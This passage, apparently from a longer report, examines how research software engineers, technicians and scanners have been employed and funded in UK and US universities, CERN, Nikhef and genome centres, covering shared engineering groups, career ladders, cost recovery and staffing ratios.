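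The institute tried to reduce that risk before the 2021 exercise by publishing advice on how to submit software. *REF 2021 Software Output Guidance* (Jay, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the assessment panels approved the advice.

The rules for the next exercise go further. Guidance from REF 2029 (2025), last updated in January 2026, lists software and code among the outputs that universities can submit, and panels must not favour any form of output over another. The author can belong to any profession, but must have worked at the university for at least a year at 0.2 FTE or more, in a role with an explicit expectation of research activity, which includes enabling or supporting research. Kelly Vere, deputy co-chair of a REF advisory panel, confirms in *Recognising all those who drive research excellence* that code written by an RSE is eligible even if no academic was involved.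 An engineer whose job description came from the IT department and doesn't mention research could still be excluded.

The committees may be as cautious as before. Each subject area submits a fixed number of outputs, based on its number of academic staff, so every program a university submits takes the place of a paper. The final guidance is due in autumn 2026 and submissions close in autumn 2028 (REF 2029, 2026). Results should follow in December 2029. We won't know whether universities have behaved differently until the submissions are in.

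UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, collects information on what its grants produce. Carlin and Rainer (2025), in *Tracking research software outputs in the UK*, searched these records in February 2025. Of roughly 1.06 million outcomes, 8,988 (0.85%) were software. The number of software entries had grown by 24% since July 2023. About 45% of them had no working link, and the share with one had risen by less than one percentage point since 2023. The 45% figure may be too high because some websites block automated checks, but it would still be about 38% if every link that refused access or kept redirecting actually worked. Much of the software that public grants paid for is therefore hard for others to find.

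Carlin and Rainer also point out that credit goes mostly to new outputs, which better reporting wouldn't change. An RSE who spends a year maintaining an old program therefore gets little credit for that work, even if hundreds of researchers rely on the program.

### How much did the campaign cause?

The Software Sustainability Institute calls itself "the genesis of the Research Software Engineering movement" in a review of its own work. That calls for some scepticism, but the claim is largely true of the name, the association and the conference. Ashley Towers, the Sheffield developer, publicly thanked the campaigners for starting the movement, though he had no connection with them when he got his university to change his title in 2014.

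Universities would surely have hired more people to write research code whatever the job was called, because researchers were going to need more of it. The University of Edinburgh had set up a similar group in 1990, and by 2017 it had grown into a self-supporting centre with just under a hundred employees. Baxter and colleagues noted in 2012 that UCL and Bristol were already creating software groups and that EPSRC had just announced fellowships for software developers. In the United States, the Moore and Sloan foundations were paying for academic data scientists whose work had a lot in common with an RSE's.

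Credit for the 2015 fellowships and the spread of groups is harder to assign. By Hettrick's own account, EPSRC saw a need for the role in 2012, but the campaigners lobbied it and gave it an organised community to fund. Hetherington led both the Oxford discussion and the UCL group, so even that first group isn't clearly separate from the campaign. Nobody seems to have compared Britain with a similar country that had no campaign, and one would be hard to find now that the idea has spread so widely.

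The national laboratories offer a partial comparison with universities. By 2017 Diamond, the national synchrotron, and the Culham fusion laboratory already employed software specialists on formal career paths. Brett and colleagues thought that these laboratories kept their staff longer as a result, but gave no figures. The laboratories needed software as universities did, but had more freedom to create posts. This suggests that demand can create jobs, but that a career also depends on the employer's personnel rules, which the campaign has found much harder to change.

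## How does a shared engineering group work, and who pays for it?

A shared engineering group is a central university team that hires its engineers out to researchers. Several universities had followed UCL in setting one up, as Simon Hettrick explained in *The secret behind the growth of RSE Groups in the UK* (2018). He had assumed that universities would have to change their policies before research groups could keep their engineers, but by 2018 he thought shared groups were working better. Researchers pay only when they need an engineer, and a whole university has enough work to keep several busy. A growing team also needs senior people to run larger projects, which gives junior engineers a post to aim for.

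### One project, from request to maintenance

Suppose a biologist's group relies on a program that tracks cells in microscope films. The doctoral student who wrote it is leaving, and nobody else can get it to run. The biologist thinks an engineer working half time for six months could rework it so that her next student can install and change it. The biologist is invented, but real engineering groups work in the ways described here.

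A researcher at the University of Leeds fills in a form with the scope, technical requirements and timetable, then goes through it in a one-to-one meeting (*Research Consultancy Service Catalogue*, 2024). At the University of Notre Dame in the United States, a manager first checks whether the work suits the software group's skills and purpose, and further meetings settle what the researcher needs and can spend. *Research Software Development & Management in Universities* (Katz, McHenry and colleagues, 2019) compares Notre Dame's group with those at the University of Manchester and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The University of Sheffield tells researchers who want to pay from a new grant to contact its engineers before applying, so that the team can schedule its staff.

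The group then has to find an engineer with time available. It counts time in full-time equivalents (FTE), where 1 FTE is one person working full time. Manchester has found that 0.2 FTE, or a day a week, is about the least time that is useful to a project, and it often allocates around 0.5. Manchester spreads its staff costs across all projects instead of naming an engineer for each, so it can switch engineers when the work changes. When one project's requirements changed unexpectedly, it replaced a mobile developer with a web developer at short notice. NCSA tries to limit each person to two projects at a time, or three at most.

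The biologist still has work to do once the project starts, because an engineer can't decide for her whether two touching cells count as one. Northwestern University's *Partnership Guidelines* tell researchers to expect weekly meetings for most projects, and warn that the university may cancel a project that stalls for lack of their input. Notre Dame gives each team a "product owner", who manages the budget and represents the researcher within the team. If the biologist decides halfway through that she also wants to track cells in three dimensions, she may have to renegotiate. Under NCSA's rules, she would discuss the change with the engineer and the group lead, who would check that they had the time and skills before updating the statement of work.

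After six months, a researcher should have a documented program that her next student can install. A year later, an update to other software may break it. The University of Bristol (2025) agrees on maintenance as well as deliverables when it takes on a project. At Princeton University, she could apply for a small maintenance project in the next round. NCSA builds general tools that several projects share, so a new project can pay to improve software built for an earlier one. That works best for programs that resemble other people's. If hers doesn't, she may have no money to repair it, though the engineer who knows the code probably still works at the university.

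### Short allocations and long embedding

A shared group suits six-month jobs because few good people would move to a university for such a short post. Hettrick found that a number of groups did many projects lasting three to six months. Researchers often pay for these with money left at the end of a grant. Some use the unspent salary of an assistant who left early, according to the *Report on the Third Workshop on Sustainable Software for Science* (2016).

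Princeton's central group consists largely of embedded engineers, who each work inside one research group for a long period, whoever formally employs them. Its director described the system in *An RSE Group Model* (Cosden, 2022). A department, institute or single PI that wants an engineer sends a one-page letter, meets the group's leaders and then writes a proposal of up to three pages. A committee of academics judges whether an engineer would make a clear difference to the research and whether the objectives are achievable. The proposals improved noticeably after Princeton introduced the letter and the meeting.

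The engineer then spends about 85% of her time on the partner's software. She spends the rest on training and on activities with the other engineers, such as reviewing one another's code. When the partner is a whole department, its academics bid for shares of her time, usually for six to nine months each.

Cosden observed that engineers could contribute in much greater depth after a year or two with the same partner. But when an engineer leaves, the project may stop completely until Princeton has hired and trained a replacement. Princeton also finds it extremely difficult to move an engineer to a different partner who could make better use of her skills. Katz and colleagues note that an engineer may never learn enough of the science on a very short project and may be cut off from the other engineers after a very long one.

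The choice probably depends most on how stable the task is. The cell-tracking program has a clear end point, so a short allocation should be enough. A group that rewrites its analysis every month needs someone who follows the research closely. Sheffield offers anything from one day to half of an engineer's time. It advises groups that want a full-time engineer to recruit their own, and helps with the hiring.

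### Free work, charges and central money

James Hetherington, who founded UCL's group, had worked in start-up companies and treated the group like one. It did a few projects for free, which showed researchers that the team was useful, and demand was soon extremely high, he recalls in the Society of Research Software Engineering's *UCL* (2018). The group could then move towards cost recovery, which means funding a service by charging its users, usually through their grants. Hetherington advises people who want to start a group not to argue for better jobs for programmers, because "Nobody cares!" He suggests telling managers how much grant money the university wastes on software that people throw away when a project ends.

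UCL had three posts in 2012 and about eight people by 2016 or 2017. By 2025 the team had about 60, including data scientists and other specialists, according to Aalto Scientific Computing's *RSE report from visiting University College London Advanced Research Computing*. All of them have permanent contracts. UCL lets the team hire six people a year without knowing exactly which projects they will work on, because past demand suggests there will be enough work.

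Most groups combine charges with money from the university. All but one of the British groups that contributed to Hettrick's article had institutional support. The exception was presumably his own group at Southampton, which had to recover 100% of its costs from projects. Manchester's IT department underwrites its engineers' salaries, so nobody's job depends on a particular grant. Notre Dame's software group is funded entirely by grants, contracts and other collaborations but still hires people permanently. It manages this by generally hiring only when it is certain of funding for six to eight months.

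Charges vary a great deal. If a full-time year has 220 working days, the biologist's project takes 55. It would cost about £21,000 at Sheffield's rate for internal grants, £384 a day, and about £25,000 at Imperial College London's rate of £450 a day. King's Digital Lab's *How does KDL determine its costs for partners and funders?* lists daily rates of £826 to £983.78, depending on the funder, which would bring the cost to about £45,000 to £54,000.

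These rates cover different things, so they don't show that one group is more efficient than another. Sheffield charges the average cost of an engineer plus an administration cost, while King's bases its rate on the cost of running the lab. Where the rate is low, the university is probably paying for more of the management and idle time. CASC, a coalition of American academic computing centres, warns in *Models for Sustainability and Strategic Advancement of Institutional Research Computing and Data* (2026) that charges below full cost can't sustain such a service. But full charges can look expensive, as Bristol admits of its own rate, and a PI at Notre Dame can find a student or postdoc who costs less.

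Princeton relies more on central university funding. A partner typically pays up to half of an engineer's salary for one to three years, and the university pays the rest. The engineer is a permanent employee, so the group looks for another partner if the partnership ends. A partner can also pay the whole salary, but the post may then end when the partner's funding does.

The group started in December 2016 with one manager and one engineer. It had 14 research software engineers in late 2022, and by 2026 it had 36 working in 23 academic units (Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim, 2026, *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder*). Researchers clearly wanted engineers, but the university had also provided money for at least ten more posts, and the group might have grown much more slowly without it.

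### When does pooling work?

UCL can promise permanent jobs because somebody always has a new project when another one ends. A simple calculation, using made-up numbers, shows how much this depends on research groups needing help at different times.

Suppose ten research groups each need an average of 0.4 full-time equivalents (FTE) of engineering, or two days a week. Each group's need varies from month to month, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.3 FTE, which is 75% of the average need. If one group hired an engineer for two days a week, that engineer would often have far too much work or almost none.

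Together the groups need 4 FTE on average. If their needs are independent, one group's busy month will often coincide with another's quiet one. The standard deviation of the total is then 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95 FTE, which is 24% of the average.

But groups may well be busy at the same time. If n groups each have standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5 this is 10 × 0.09 × 5.5 = 4.95, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 FTE, or 56% of the average.

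The last column of the table shows how many engineers would cover a month when need is one standard deviation above average.

| Arrangement | Average need (FTE) | Standard deviation (FTE) | Relative variation | Engineers needed (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups, each on its own | 0.4 each | 0.3 each | 75% | 7.0 in total |
| One pool, independent needs | 4.0 | 0.95 | 24% | 4.95 |
| One pool, correlation of 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 56% | 6.2 |

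Pooling saves about two engineers when the groups' needs are independent, and less than one when the correlation between their needs is 0.5. Adding more groups would hardly help in the second case, because the relative variation can't fall below 53% however many join. The needs of ten groups working towards the same conference deadline could easily be this strongly correlated, and those groups would get much less from a pool than ten groups in different fields. Similarly, according to the 2016 workshop report, a university-wide programme can withstand changes in any one field's funding.

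The calculation also assumes that every engineer can do every job. If only one person in the pool can program graphics processors, the groups that need this skill all share that one engineer.

### Career ladders

Princeton's group lost engineers to industry in its early years. In the five years before November 2022, the group averaged fewer than nine members, and six engineers left for outside employers. It had only two grades for engineers, RSE and Senior RSE, and in a 2021 poll staff named a clearer career path as one of the main improvements they wanted.

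In November 2022, Princeton introduced a new ladder with six levels: Associate, RSE I, RSE II, Senior, Lead and Principal. From Lead upwards there are two tracks, one for technical specialists and one for engineers who also manage up to three others. The directors who run the whole group have a separate track. An excellent programmer can therefore reach the top engineering grade without managing anybody. When a university promotes only managers, some of its best engineers become managers reluctantly. Princeton also wrote standard job descriptions, adjusted pay to match the market, and cut the time to approve a new post from up to several months to a few weeks.

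Only two engineers left for outside employers in the next three years, although the group was more than three times as large. Cosden and colleagues describe this as a fall in turnover from 70% to 7%, but the first figure covers five years and the second covers three, so the annual rates are about 14% and 2%. The improvement is still large, but it is based on eight departures. Higher pay may explain part of it, and many of the later engineers had only just arrived. Cosden and colleagues accept that the ladder is unlikely to be the only cause.

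UCL also lets people become senior through technical work alone. Its career ladder covers five professions, including RSEs and data scientists, and has a promotion round every year. *Research Technical Professional Career Paths in UCL's Advanced Research Computing Centre* (Cooper, Swann and Langridge, 2025) reports that turnover has fallen year on year but gives no figures.

A career ladder doesn't provide the money for its higher grades. Some of Princeton's engineers depend on grants that can't support a more senior post. Others are the only engineer on their project, so they have no team to lead and may have to change projects to get promoted.

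### How shared groups get into trouble

Gaps between grants are the most obvious danger. Some people at universities call the problem "funding Jenga", because grants of different sizes come and go unpredictably while the group tries to survive. NCSA assigns its engineers to large, long projects where it can, and fits small ones around them. Southampton's group had an advantage that few others have. It shared premises with the Software Sustainability Institute and could move people onto the institute's work between contracts, according to the Society of Research Software Engineering's *University of Southampton* (2018).

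Maintenance is harder to fund than new work, even when the group has plenty of projects. *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* (2026) describes a gap between grants for developing new software and grants for improving large, established packages. Grants also seldom pay for managing a group or writing the next proposal. Maintainers get little credit, and Druskat, Atkinson and colleagues argue in *Telling Our Success Stories* (2025) that as a result they burn out, tools become unreliable and people keep rebuilding what already exists. At a 2024 meeting, American grant-holders discussed one remedy, in which a research funder pays for the first three years and the university pays after that (*2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting*, 2025). This would give the software a longer life, provided the university did pay.

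Some researchers treat the engineers as a service desk. Bristol's group lists "Not always seen as research partners" among the drawbacks of its model, in which researchers buy engineers' time by the day. Katz and colleagues complain that they constantly have to explain that RSEs aren't IT staff. The confusion is understandable at Manchester, where the group is part of IT Services and its members also answer support tickets. Princeton found that walk-in requests can overwhelm engineers who accept jobs informally. Its published partnership guide explains the role to researchers in advance and recommends making the engineer a co-author of any paper that would have been impossible without her.

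Departures to industry are a problem outside universities too. *For the Public Good* (Mundt, Beattie and colleagues, 2023), written by RSEs and allies from eight American national organisations, lists hiring and retention as one of three areas that need to improve. A shared group has some protection against departures that a single laboratory lacks. At NCSA, each project has a month of a senior developer's time, partly so that somebody still knows the project if a newer engineer leaves.

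University finances are the newest threat. In June 2026 the University of Hertfordshire announced 200 job cuts that would include technical staff, in a crisis that had already eliminated 30,000 jobs in British higher education, according to Times Higher Education's *Hertfordshire to cut 200 jobs in bid to save £20 million*. Universities with well-known RSE groups have shed staff too. The Tab's *The Russell Group universities that cut the most of your lecturers’ jobs* (2026) used annual accounts for 2024–25 to count 614 jobs lost at Sheffield, 387 at UCL and 234 at Manchester. These totals cover whole universities and include people who left voluntarily or whose contracts ended, so they don't directly measure losses among engineers. UCL's engineering team still had permission to hire in 2025. In the United States, Higher Ed Dive reported that Carnegie Mellon University laid off 75 people,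 a tenth of the staff, at its Software Engineering Institute. The institute is a federally funded research centre, not a campus pool, but the cuts show that engineers who depend heavily on one funder can lose their jobs.

These decisions can hurt a group that depends on central money, while a bad year for grants can hurt one that recovers all its costs from them. Drawing on both sources should be safer, though pooling again helps less if the university and its researchers run short of money at the same time.

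### University or laboratory?

Engineers from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 22 neuroscience laboratories, argue in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs a career path for software engineers* that the university should employ engineers, rather than each laboratory hiring its own. An engineer employed by a PI depends on that laboratory's budget for her salary and the length of her job. She can't easily take her expertise to another project, and she can't hire or manage junior engineers. In a large collaboration, her own PI and the lead engineer at another university may give her conflicting priorities. Richard Darst of Aalto University, who wrote the account of UCL, thinks academic departments could employ engineers in principle but aren't currently set up to teach, supervise or promote them.

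These are good arguments about careers but weaker ones about research, because a PI who employs an engineer directly can change the engineer's priorities immediately. A shared engineer may be committed to another group for half the week, and the fee for her time can include managers and administration that the PI doesn't want. The International Brain Laboratory's engineers spent years building tools for one scientific programme, so its success may owe as much to their long commitment to the science as to who employed them. That makes it an unclear example of the benefits of university-wide pools. The Transmitter essay also concedes that central groups wouldn't end the problem of two bosses in collaborations between universities.

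Southampton's team had only four people in 2018, too few to cover many specialisms or absorb a sudden departure. Princeton has more engineers, but Cosden and colleagues caution that its approach may not work at larger universities where departments are more independent.

An organization can get some of the benefits of a central group without moving engineers into one. Strassler (2025), in *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, describes an internal study of software work in one of the laboratory's divisions. The study recommended standard software tools and a database for matching people to projects, both of which could help engineers even if they stayed in separate teams.

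A university can also employ an engineer who spends nearly all her time with researchers. In April 2025, Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer I* (2025) advertised a post in several research teams of an initiative on natural and artificial minds. The engineer would also belong to the central group. At UCL, a research group can hire its own engineer, often as a postdoc, while the central team helps with recruitment and supports the work. If all goes well, the engineer can join the central team permanently when the grant ends. The PI gets a dedicated engineer for the length of the grant, and the engineer doesn't have to spend the last year looking for a job. UCL can offer this because its central team is always hiring, which a team of four couldn't do.

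## How does CERN divide work among physicists, engineers and technicians?

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has its own machines that need engineers and technicians all year round, whereas a university's shared engineering group has to keep finding new projects for its engineers. The largest of these machines is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide. CERN employs the people who build and run its accelerators, but most of the physicists who study the collisions are "users", visiting researchers whose own universities and institutes pay them.

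### What the staff do for the users

In 2019 the departments for beams, engineering and technology employed 1,289 of CERN's 2,660 staff, according to CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020). Nearly all of the 12,428 users came under the experimental physics department. Most belonged to one of the large collaborations that each run a detector on the LHC. ATLAS, the biggest, had almost 4,000 users.

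CERN's staff deal with faults in the LHC for all the experiments at once, so a visiting physicist doesn't need to know how its vacuum system works. In 2025, a spring that held some metal contacts in place inside that system overheated and lost its elasticity. For the second half of the year, CERN had to limit one beam to 1.4 × 10¹¹ protons per bunch, while the other reached 1.8 × 10¹¹. All else being equal, that means 22% fewer collisions each time two bunches cross, for every experiment on the ring. The LHC still gave ATLAS about 4% more collisions than the year's target, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

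The LHC alone took up 294 FTE of staff time in 2025. Staff pay came to 58 million Swiss francs, and materials cost another 67 million. CERN's member states cover most of these costs through annual contributions. Visiting teams don't normally buy an engineer's time by the day, although they would from a university's shared group. In 2019 CERN charged only 61 of its 2,617 staff FTE to "team accounts", which belong to the visiting teams.

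The totals have changed little since then. In 2025 CERN paid for 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff from its own budget, 2% more than in 2019, and had 12,639 users. The number of fellows and graduates, who are early in their careers and on temporary contracts, rose from 770 to 1,235, partly because a new graduate programme absorbed some older ones.

### Contracts and pay

CERN's engineers and technicians have more secure contracts than the few physicists on its staff. In 2019, 69% of scientific and engineering staff and 68% of technical staff had indefinite contracts, compared with 51% of research physicists. Scientific and engineering staff had worked there for nearly 14 years on average. Overall staff turnover was 4.6%, and only 13 of the 122 people who left did so for reasons CERN classed as job-related.

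New recruits have less job security. Everyone who joined the staff in 2019 appears to have started on a limited-duration contract, and nobody on such a contract had completed more than seven years. That year, 52 people moved to an indefinite contract, while 56 left because their contracts had run out. A new engineer therefore couldn't count on staying, even though CERN's budget was secure. In 2025, 35% of staff were on limited-duration contracts, about the same share as in 2019.

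Pay has long been a complaint at CERN. Evrard (2025), in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, presented the view of the Staff Association, which negotiates for employees. Surveys for CERN's regular pay reviews found that high-tech firms in Switzerland paid on average 41% more than CERN in 2010, 31% more in 2015 and 9% more in 2021. The gap narrowed even though the last two reviews left the salary scale unchanged, so either CERN's annual adjustments outpaced pay in industry or the surveys weren't comparing the same jobs.

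Evrard also listed complaints from a survey by CERN's personnel department. Some people thought indefinite contracts came too slowly, and wondered whether it was worth applying for a temporary post after 35. Others felt their jobs had become too specialised to move to industry afterwards, or that engineers and technicians no longer worked with the latest technology. Even so, CERN had 21,255 applicants for the 213 staff vacancies it advertised in 2025, about 100 for each, though there could still be shortages in particular trades.

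### Does CERN really have so few physicists?

In 2019, 83 of CERN's 2,660 staff (3.1%) were research physicists. Another 1,196 (45%) did scientific and engineering work, and 864 (32%) did technical work. Together, these two groups had about 25 people for every research physicist.

Users do most of the physics at CERN. Of the 12,428 users, 84% were physicists and 15% were engineers or technicians sent by their home institutes. Most users were there for only part of the year. More than half of the visiting physicists spent at most a fifth of their time at CERN, and only 9% spent more than nine-tenths of it there.

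CERN groups users by the share of the year they are present, in bands such as 11–20%. The last column of the table uses the midpoint of each band, so a user in the 11–20% band counts as about 0.15 of a person. The table leaves out administrators and manual workers, since nearly all of the manual workers on the staff were firefighters.

| Type of work, end of 2019 | Staff | Fellows and other associates | Users | Users, weighted by presence |
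|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research physics | 83 | 972 | 10,457 | about 3,040 |
| Scientific and engineering | 1,196 | 1,258 | 1,242 | about 360 |
| Technical | 864 | 228 | 653 | about 200 |

If everyone counts equally, there were 11,512 physicists and 5,441 engineers and technicians, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. If users count only for the time they spent at CERN, there were about 4,100 people in each of these two groups, a ratio of 1 to 1.

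The second ratio better reflects who is on the site, but it understates the amount of physics work because users who have gone home may still be analysing CERN data full time. It also leaves out engineers and technicians who build parts of a detector at their home institutes and never register as users. Some of the associates probably shouldn't count as full-time. About 500 of them were visiting the theory department, and excluding those visitors gives roughly seven physicists for every eight engineers and technicians.

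The categories are also imprecise, since "scientific and engineering work" includes applied physicists and a few doctors as well as engineers. The true ratio could be between about 1 and 2 physicists per engineer or technician, or a little outside that range, but it is nowhere near 1 to 25.

Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for subatomic physics, takes part in experiments at CERN. It combines an institute of the Dutch research council with groups at several universities. At the end of 2022, its scientific groups had 243 people, including 96 permanent scientists, 111 doctoral candidates and 36 postdocs. It also had 80 technical staff, with 29 in mechanical technology, 27 in electronics and 24 in computing. That is about three scientists for each member of the technical staff. The numbers in *Nikhef Intro CAS* (Visser, 2024) give almost the same ratio.

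Nikhef needs fewer technical staff per scientist than CERN, presumably because it has no large accelerator to run. More than half of its scientists were doctoral candidates or postdocs, who would usually leave within a few years. It had 0.8 permanent-scale technical posts for each permanent scientist. Visser lists technical support among what the institute offers its university partners, so a physics department can join a large experiment without hiring staff for a mechanical workshop.

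### The women who scanned film

Particle physics once needed another large group of technical staff to examine photographs. From the 1950s, many experiments used bubble chambers, tanks of superheated liquid in which a charged particle left a trail of bubbles. Cameras photographed the trails from several angles, and one experiment could produce hundreds of thousands of pictures. The historian Peter Galison described the staff who examined them in *Image and Logic* (1997). Most were women without physics degrees, whom the laboratories trained for the job.

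A worker called a scanner projected each picture onto a table and looked for patterns that the physicists had specified. One was a V that seemed to start from nowhere, which could mean that an uncharged particle had decayed into two charged ones. She or a colleague then measured points along the tracks. A computer program calculated each particle's momentum from the curve of its track in a magnetic field, and the physicists interpreted the results.

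Scanners missed some events, so laboratories often gave part of the film to a second scanner. Suppose one scanner finds 180 events, the other finds 170, and 153 are on both lists. The first scanner found 153 of the second's 170, which suggests she finds about 90% of events. Her 180 events are then about 90% of the total, so the film contains about 200. Together the two scanners found 197, so they both missed about three. This estimate is too low if some events are hard for anyone to see. Still, physicists could estimate how reliable a scanner was, whereas Robert Boyle's readers had only his word for what his assistants saw.

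Galison described two approaches to automating the work. Luis Alvarez's group in Berkeley built machines that helped scanners measure tracks, but relied on people to recognise the patterns. At CERN, Lew Kowarski hoped that computers would eventually recognise the patterns as well. With the measuring machines of the 1960s, someone generally still had to indicate roughly where the interesting tracks were. The scanners' job disappeared mainly because laboratories replaced film during the 1970s and 1980s with electronic detectors, which produced signals that a computer could read directly.

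Software now does the work of the people who scanned film. The *Roadmap for Software for UK Particle Physics* (2026) comes from CCP-TEPP, a British project that is planning shared software support for the field. It describes one set of programs that selects which events to store and another that groups the detector's signals into tracks. Laboratories had hired and trained people specifically to scan film, but they left much of the new software to the physicists.

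### Who looks after the software?

Doctoral students and postdocs have long written a large share of the code in particle physics. CERN's experiments had nearly 3,700 doctoral students in 2025. CERN also employs software specialists, and its computing department had 220 staff in 2019. ROOT, the field's standard package for storing and analysing data, began at CERN. But each experiment generally has its own version of the programs that process its data, and physicists are largely responsible for analysing those data.

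Some of this is justified. CCP-TEPP points out that groups deliberately write separate analysis programs so that they can check one another's results, and nobody wants a single program for everything. The LHC has one owner, and a broken magnet stops everyone's work, whereas a mistake in one group's analysis code may affect only that group. Often nobody outside the group has the job of finding such mistakes.

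Those reasons don't explain why shared programs go without a maintainer. The maintainer of FORM, which theorists use for very long algebraic calculations, recently retired, and so did the person who wrote three widely used packages for statistical analysis. CCP-TEPP hopes to find replacements. MILC, a simulation program that one collaboration still relies on, has no maintainer.

CCP-TEPP blames a lack of funding as well as the culture of the discipline. British particle physics has had almost no money set aside for software engineering, except to make programs run faster. Many good programmers have left for fields that value their skills more. Others have felt pressure to do more physics and less software, though CCP-TEPP describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. Physics and astronomy is the most common background among British RSEs, but many of those who trained as physicists now work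 on something else.

Supercomputing centres are switching to graphics processors, and a group whose program can't use them may lose access to the machines. Sometimes another program that can use them already exists, but the group has to check that it gives the same results as the old one. CCP-TEPP estimates that this check could take a substantial part of a doctorate or a postdoctoral post, and the resulting paper would count for less than one on new physics, so researchers have less incentive to do the work.

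An RSE could do the checking instead. Participants at both of CCP-TEPP's 2025 workshops, in Edinburgh and Warwick, wanted engineers who would stay with a research group long term and have career paths like those of academics. They valued central RSE groups for short jobs, such as adapting a program to a new type of processor, but thought even two or three years inside a research group was too short, because by the time an engineer knows the software well, her contract is over.

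Long-term posts of this kind are rare. In lattice field theory, which simulates the forces between particles on a grid of points, CCP-TEPP found only two people in such roles, at Edinburgh and Swansea. Some groups have asked for 10–20% of an engineer's time in their main research grant, but the request has to compete with postdocs for funding. Experimental groups can use "core" posts in their grants to keep technical expertise. They can also employ a "physicist programmer", but that person usually ends up looking after the computers.

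The workshop participants suggested that one full-time engineer for every three or four academics might be enough. They would benefit from having more engineers, and CCP-TEPP offers no measurements to support the ratio. Nikhef already had a ratio of about one to four in 2022, with 23 FTE in computer technology and 91 FTE of permanent scientists. However, its computing staff may have spent much of their time running Nikhef's large computing centre.

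CCP-TEPP doesn't want engineers to take over all the maintenance, because researchers might then write careless code and expect someone else to fix it. It plans to train new students and postdocs to test and document their own programs, and to run a summer school. It admits that people have made many of these points before, and that it still isn't clear who would pay for the long-term posts or how to persuade universities to create them.

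## How did genome centres use technicians and bioinformaticians?

Genome centres hired hundreds of technicians and organised their work as a production line, similar to how particle physics laboratories had organised the women who scanned film. They also needed bioinformaticians, who write software for biological data such as genome sequences and analyse the results. Bioinformaticians' work was much harder to make routine, although many biologists treated it as routine.

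The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. Until then, small laboratories had done most sequencing, and a student or postdoc might read one gene as part of a larger study. In 1987 the biologist Leroy Hood and a co-author argued that sequencing required a trained scientist's judgement but was also repetitive and boring, so doing it on this scale would waste a lot of young talent. They wanted automated "industrial laboratories". Walter Gilbert, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on sequencing, also thought that production workers should do the job, not research scientists. Bartlett (2008) quotes both arguments in *Accomplishing Sequencing the Human Genome*.

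Coordination was another reason to concentrate the work. In Sulston and Ferry's *The Common Thread* (2002), John Sulston, who founded the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, recalls the rivalry over chromosome 22. He thought the project would never finish if about 1% of the genome could cause so much fuss. Five large centres, known as the G5, eventually did most of the sequencing. A review of Stephen Hilgartner's *Reordering Life* contrasts such centres with the "cottage industry" of ordinary laboratories, and points out that they changed how biologists shared and controlled results as well as the cost of producing them.

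### The production line at the Sanger Centre

Bartlett interviewed 27 people in 2006 at a sequencing centre that he calls only "the Institute". His description fits the Sanger Centre, which sequenced about a third of the human genome, and he admits that a generic name doesn't make it anonymous. The centre opened in the early 1990s with seven staff and had more than 500 by the end of 1999, over 300 of whom worked on sequencing. It started with the much smaller genomes of a worm and yeast, so it could develop its methods before taking on most of its share of the human genome.

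Suppose the centre had to sequence a stretch of DNA 150,000 bases long. A machine could read only about 500 bases at a time, so technicians broke many copies of the stretch into small overlapping fragments and grew each fragment in bacteria to get enough of it to sequence. They then used chemical reactions to make shorter pieces of every length, each with a fluorescent label that identified its last base. The sequencing machine sorted the pieces by length, and an optical reader recorded the colours in order. Biologists call the resulting sequence of bases for one fragment a read.

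A program called Phred turned the colours into bases, and another, Phrap, compared the reads and joined those that overlapped. Staff called finishers used a third program, Consed, to inspect the assembled sequence on screen for gaps and places where the evidence was poor. Before the finishers started, a pre-finishing team ran extra reactions on the weak spots, sometimes in several rounds.

The centre needed finishers partly because the fragments came from random places. If the reads cover the stretch c times over on average, the expected number of gaps is roughly the number of reads multiplied by e⁻ᶜ. That gives about 22 gaps with 1,200 reads (fourfold coverage) and about one with 2,400. Beyond that point, it makes more sense for someone to locate the last gap and design a reaction for it than to add more random reads. Some stretches of DNA are also hard to copy or read, so they leave gaps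 however many reads there are.

By the time of Bartlett's visits, each step had its own staff.

| Step | Main work | Usual background of the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation and sequencing ("production") | Preparing DNA, increasingly with robots, and running the machines | No degree, and often a previous job outside science |
| Pre-finishing | Varied but routine laboratory reactions to improve weak stretches | Mostly no scientific background |
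| Finishing | Assembling and checking the sequence on a computer | Nearly always a degree |
| Annotation | Marking genes and other features on the finished sequence | A doctorate |

Sulston deliberately hired people without academic qualifications for the early steps. He judged them on their school results, an interview and a test of how well they handled a pipette. In the early years, recruits started on the machines and then moved to finishing, learning the whole process as they went, and some became managers.

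The centre split production and finishing into separate teams in late 1998. Brian, a pre-finishing manager (all the names are pseudonyms), said that people immediately saw production as the lower job, although each team needed the other. In 2006 the finishers had open-plan offices with glass walls, while production was in a temporary metal building that one person called "the cowshed". According to a review of Hallam Stevens's *Life Out of Sequence* (2013), the layout of the laboratories at the Broad Institute, a large genome centre in Massachusetts, also helped reproduce divisions there.

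### A stable method and a countable product

The centre could divide the work this way because the method hardly varied between samples, so a technician didn't need to know which gene a fragment came from or why anyone wanted it. Making the method this uniform took effort. The older machines sorted DNA through slabs of gel that technicians made by hand. Chris Clee of the Sanger Centre recalled that the quality depended on who had made the gel and even on the season, because the laboratory's temperature affected it.

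The output was also easy to count. Managers could track reads and bases, and a screen in reception showed how many bases the centre had sequenced. They could also calculate the cost per base, which fell from about 16 pence in 1998 to two pence in 2002 and 0.07 pence in 2005.

Such counts would have meant little without a common measure of accuracy. Phred gave each base a quality score, Q = −10 log₁₀ P, where P is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. A score of 20 means a 1 in 100 chance of error. The project accepted at most one error in 10,000 bases of finished sequence, which corresponds to a score of 40.

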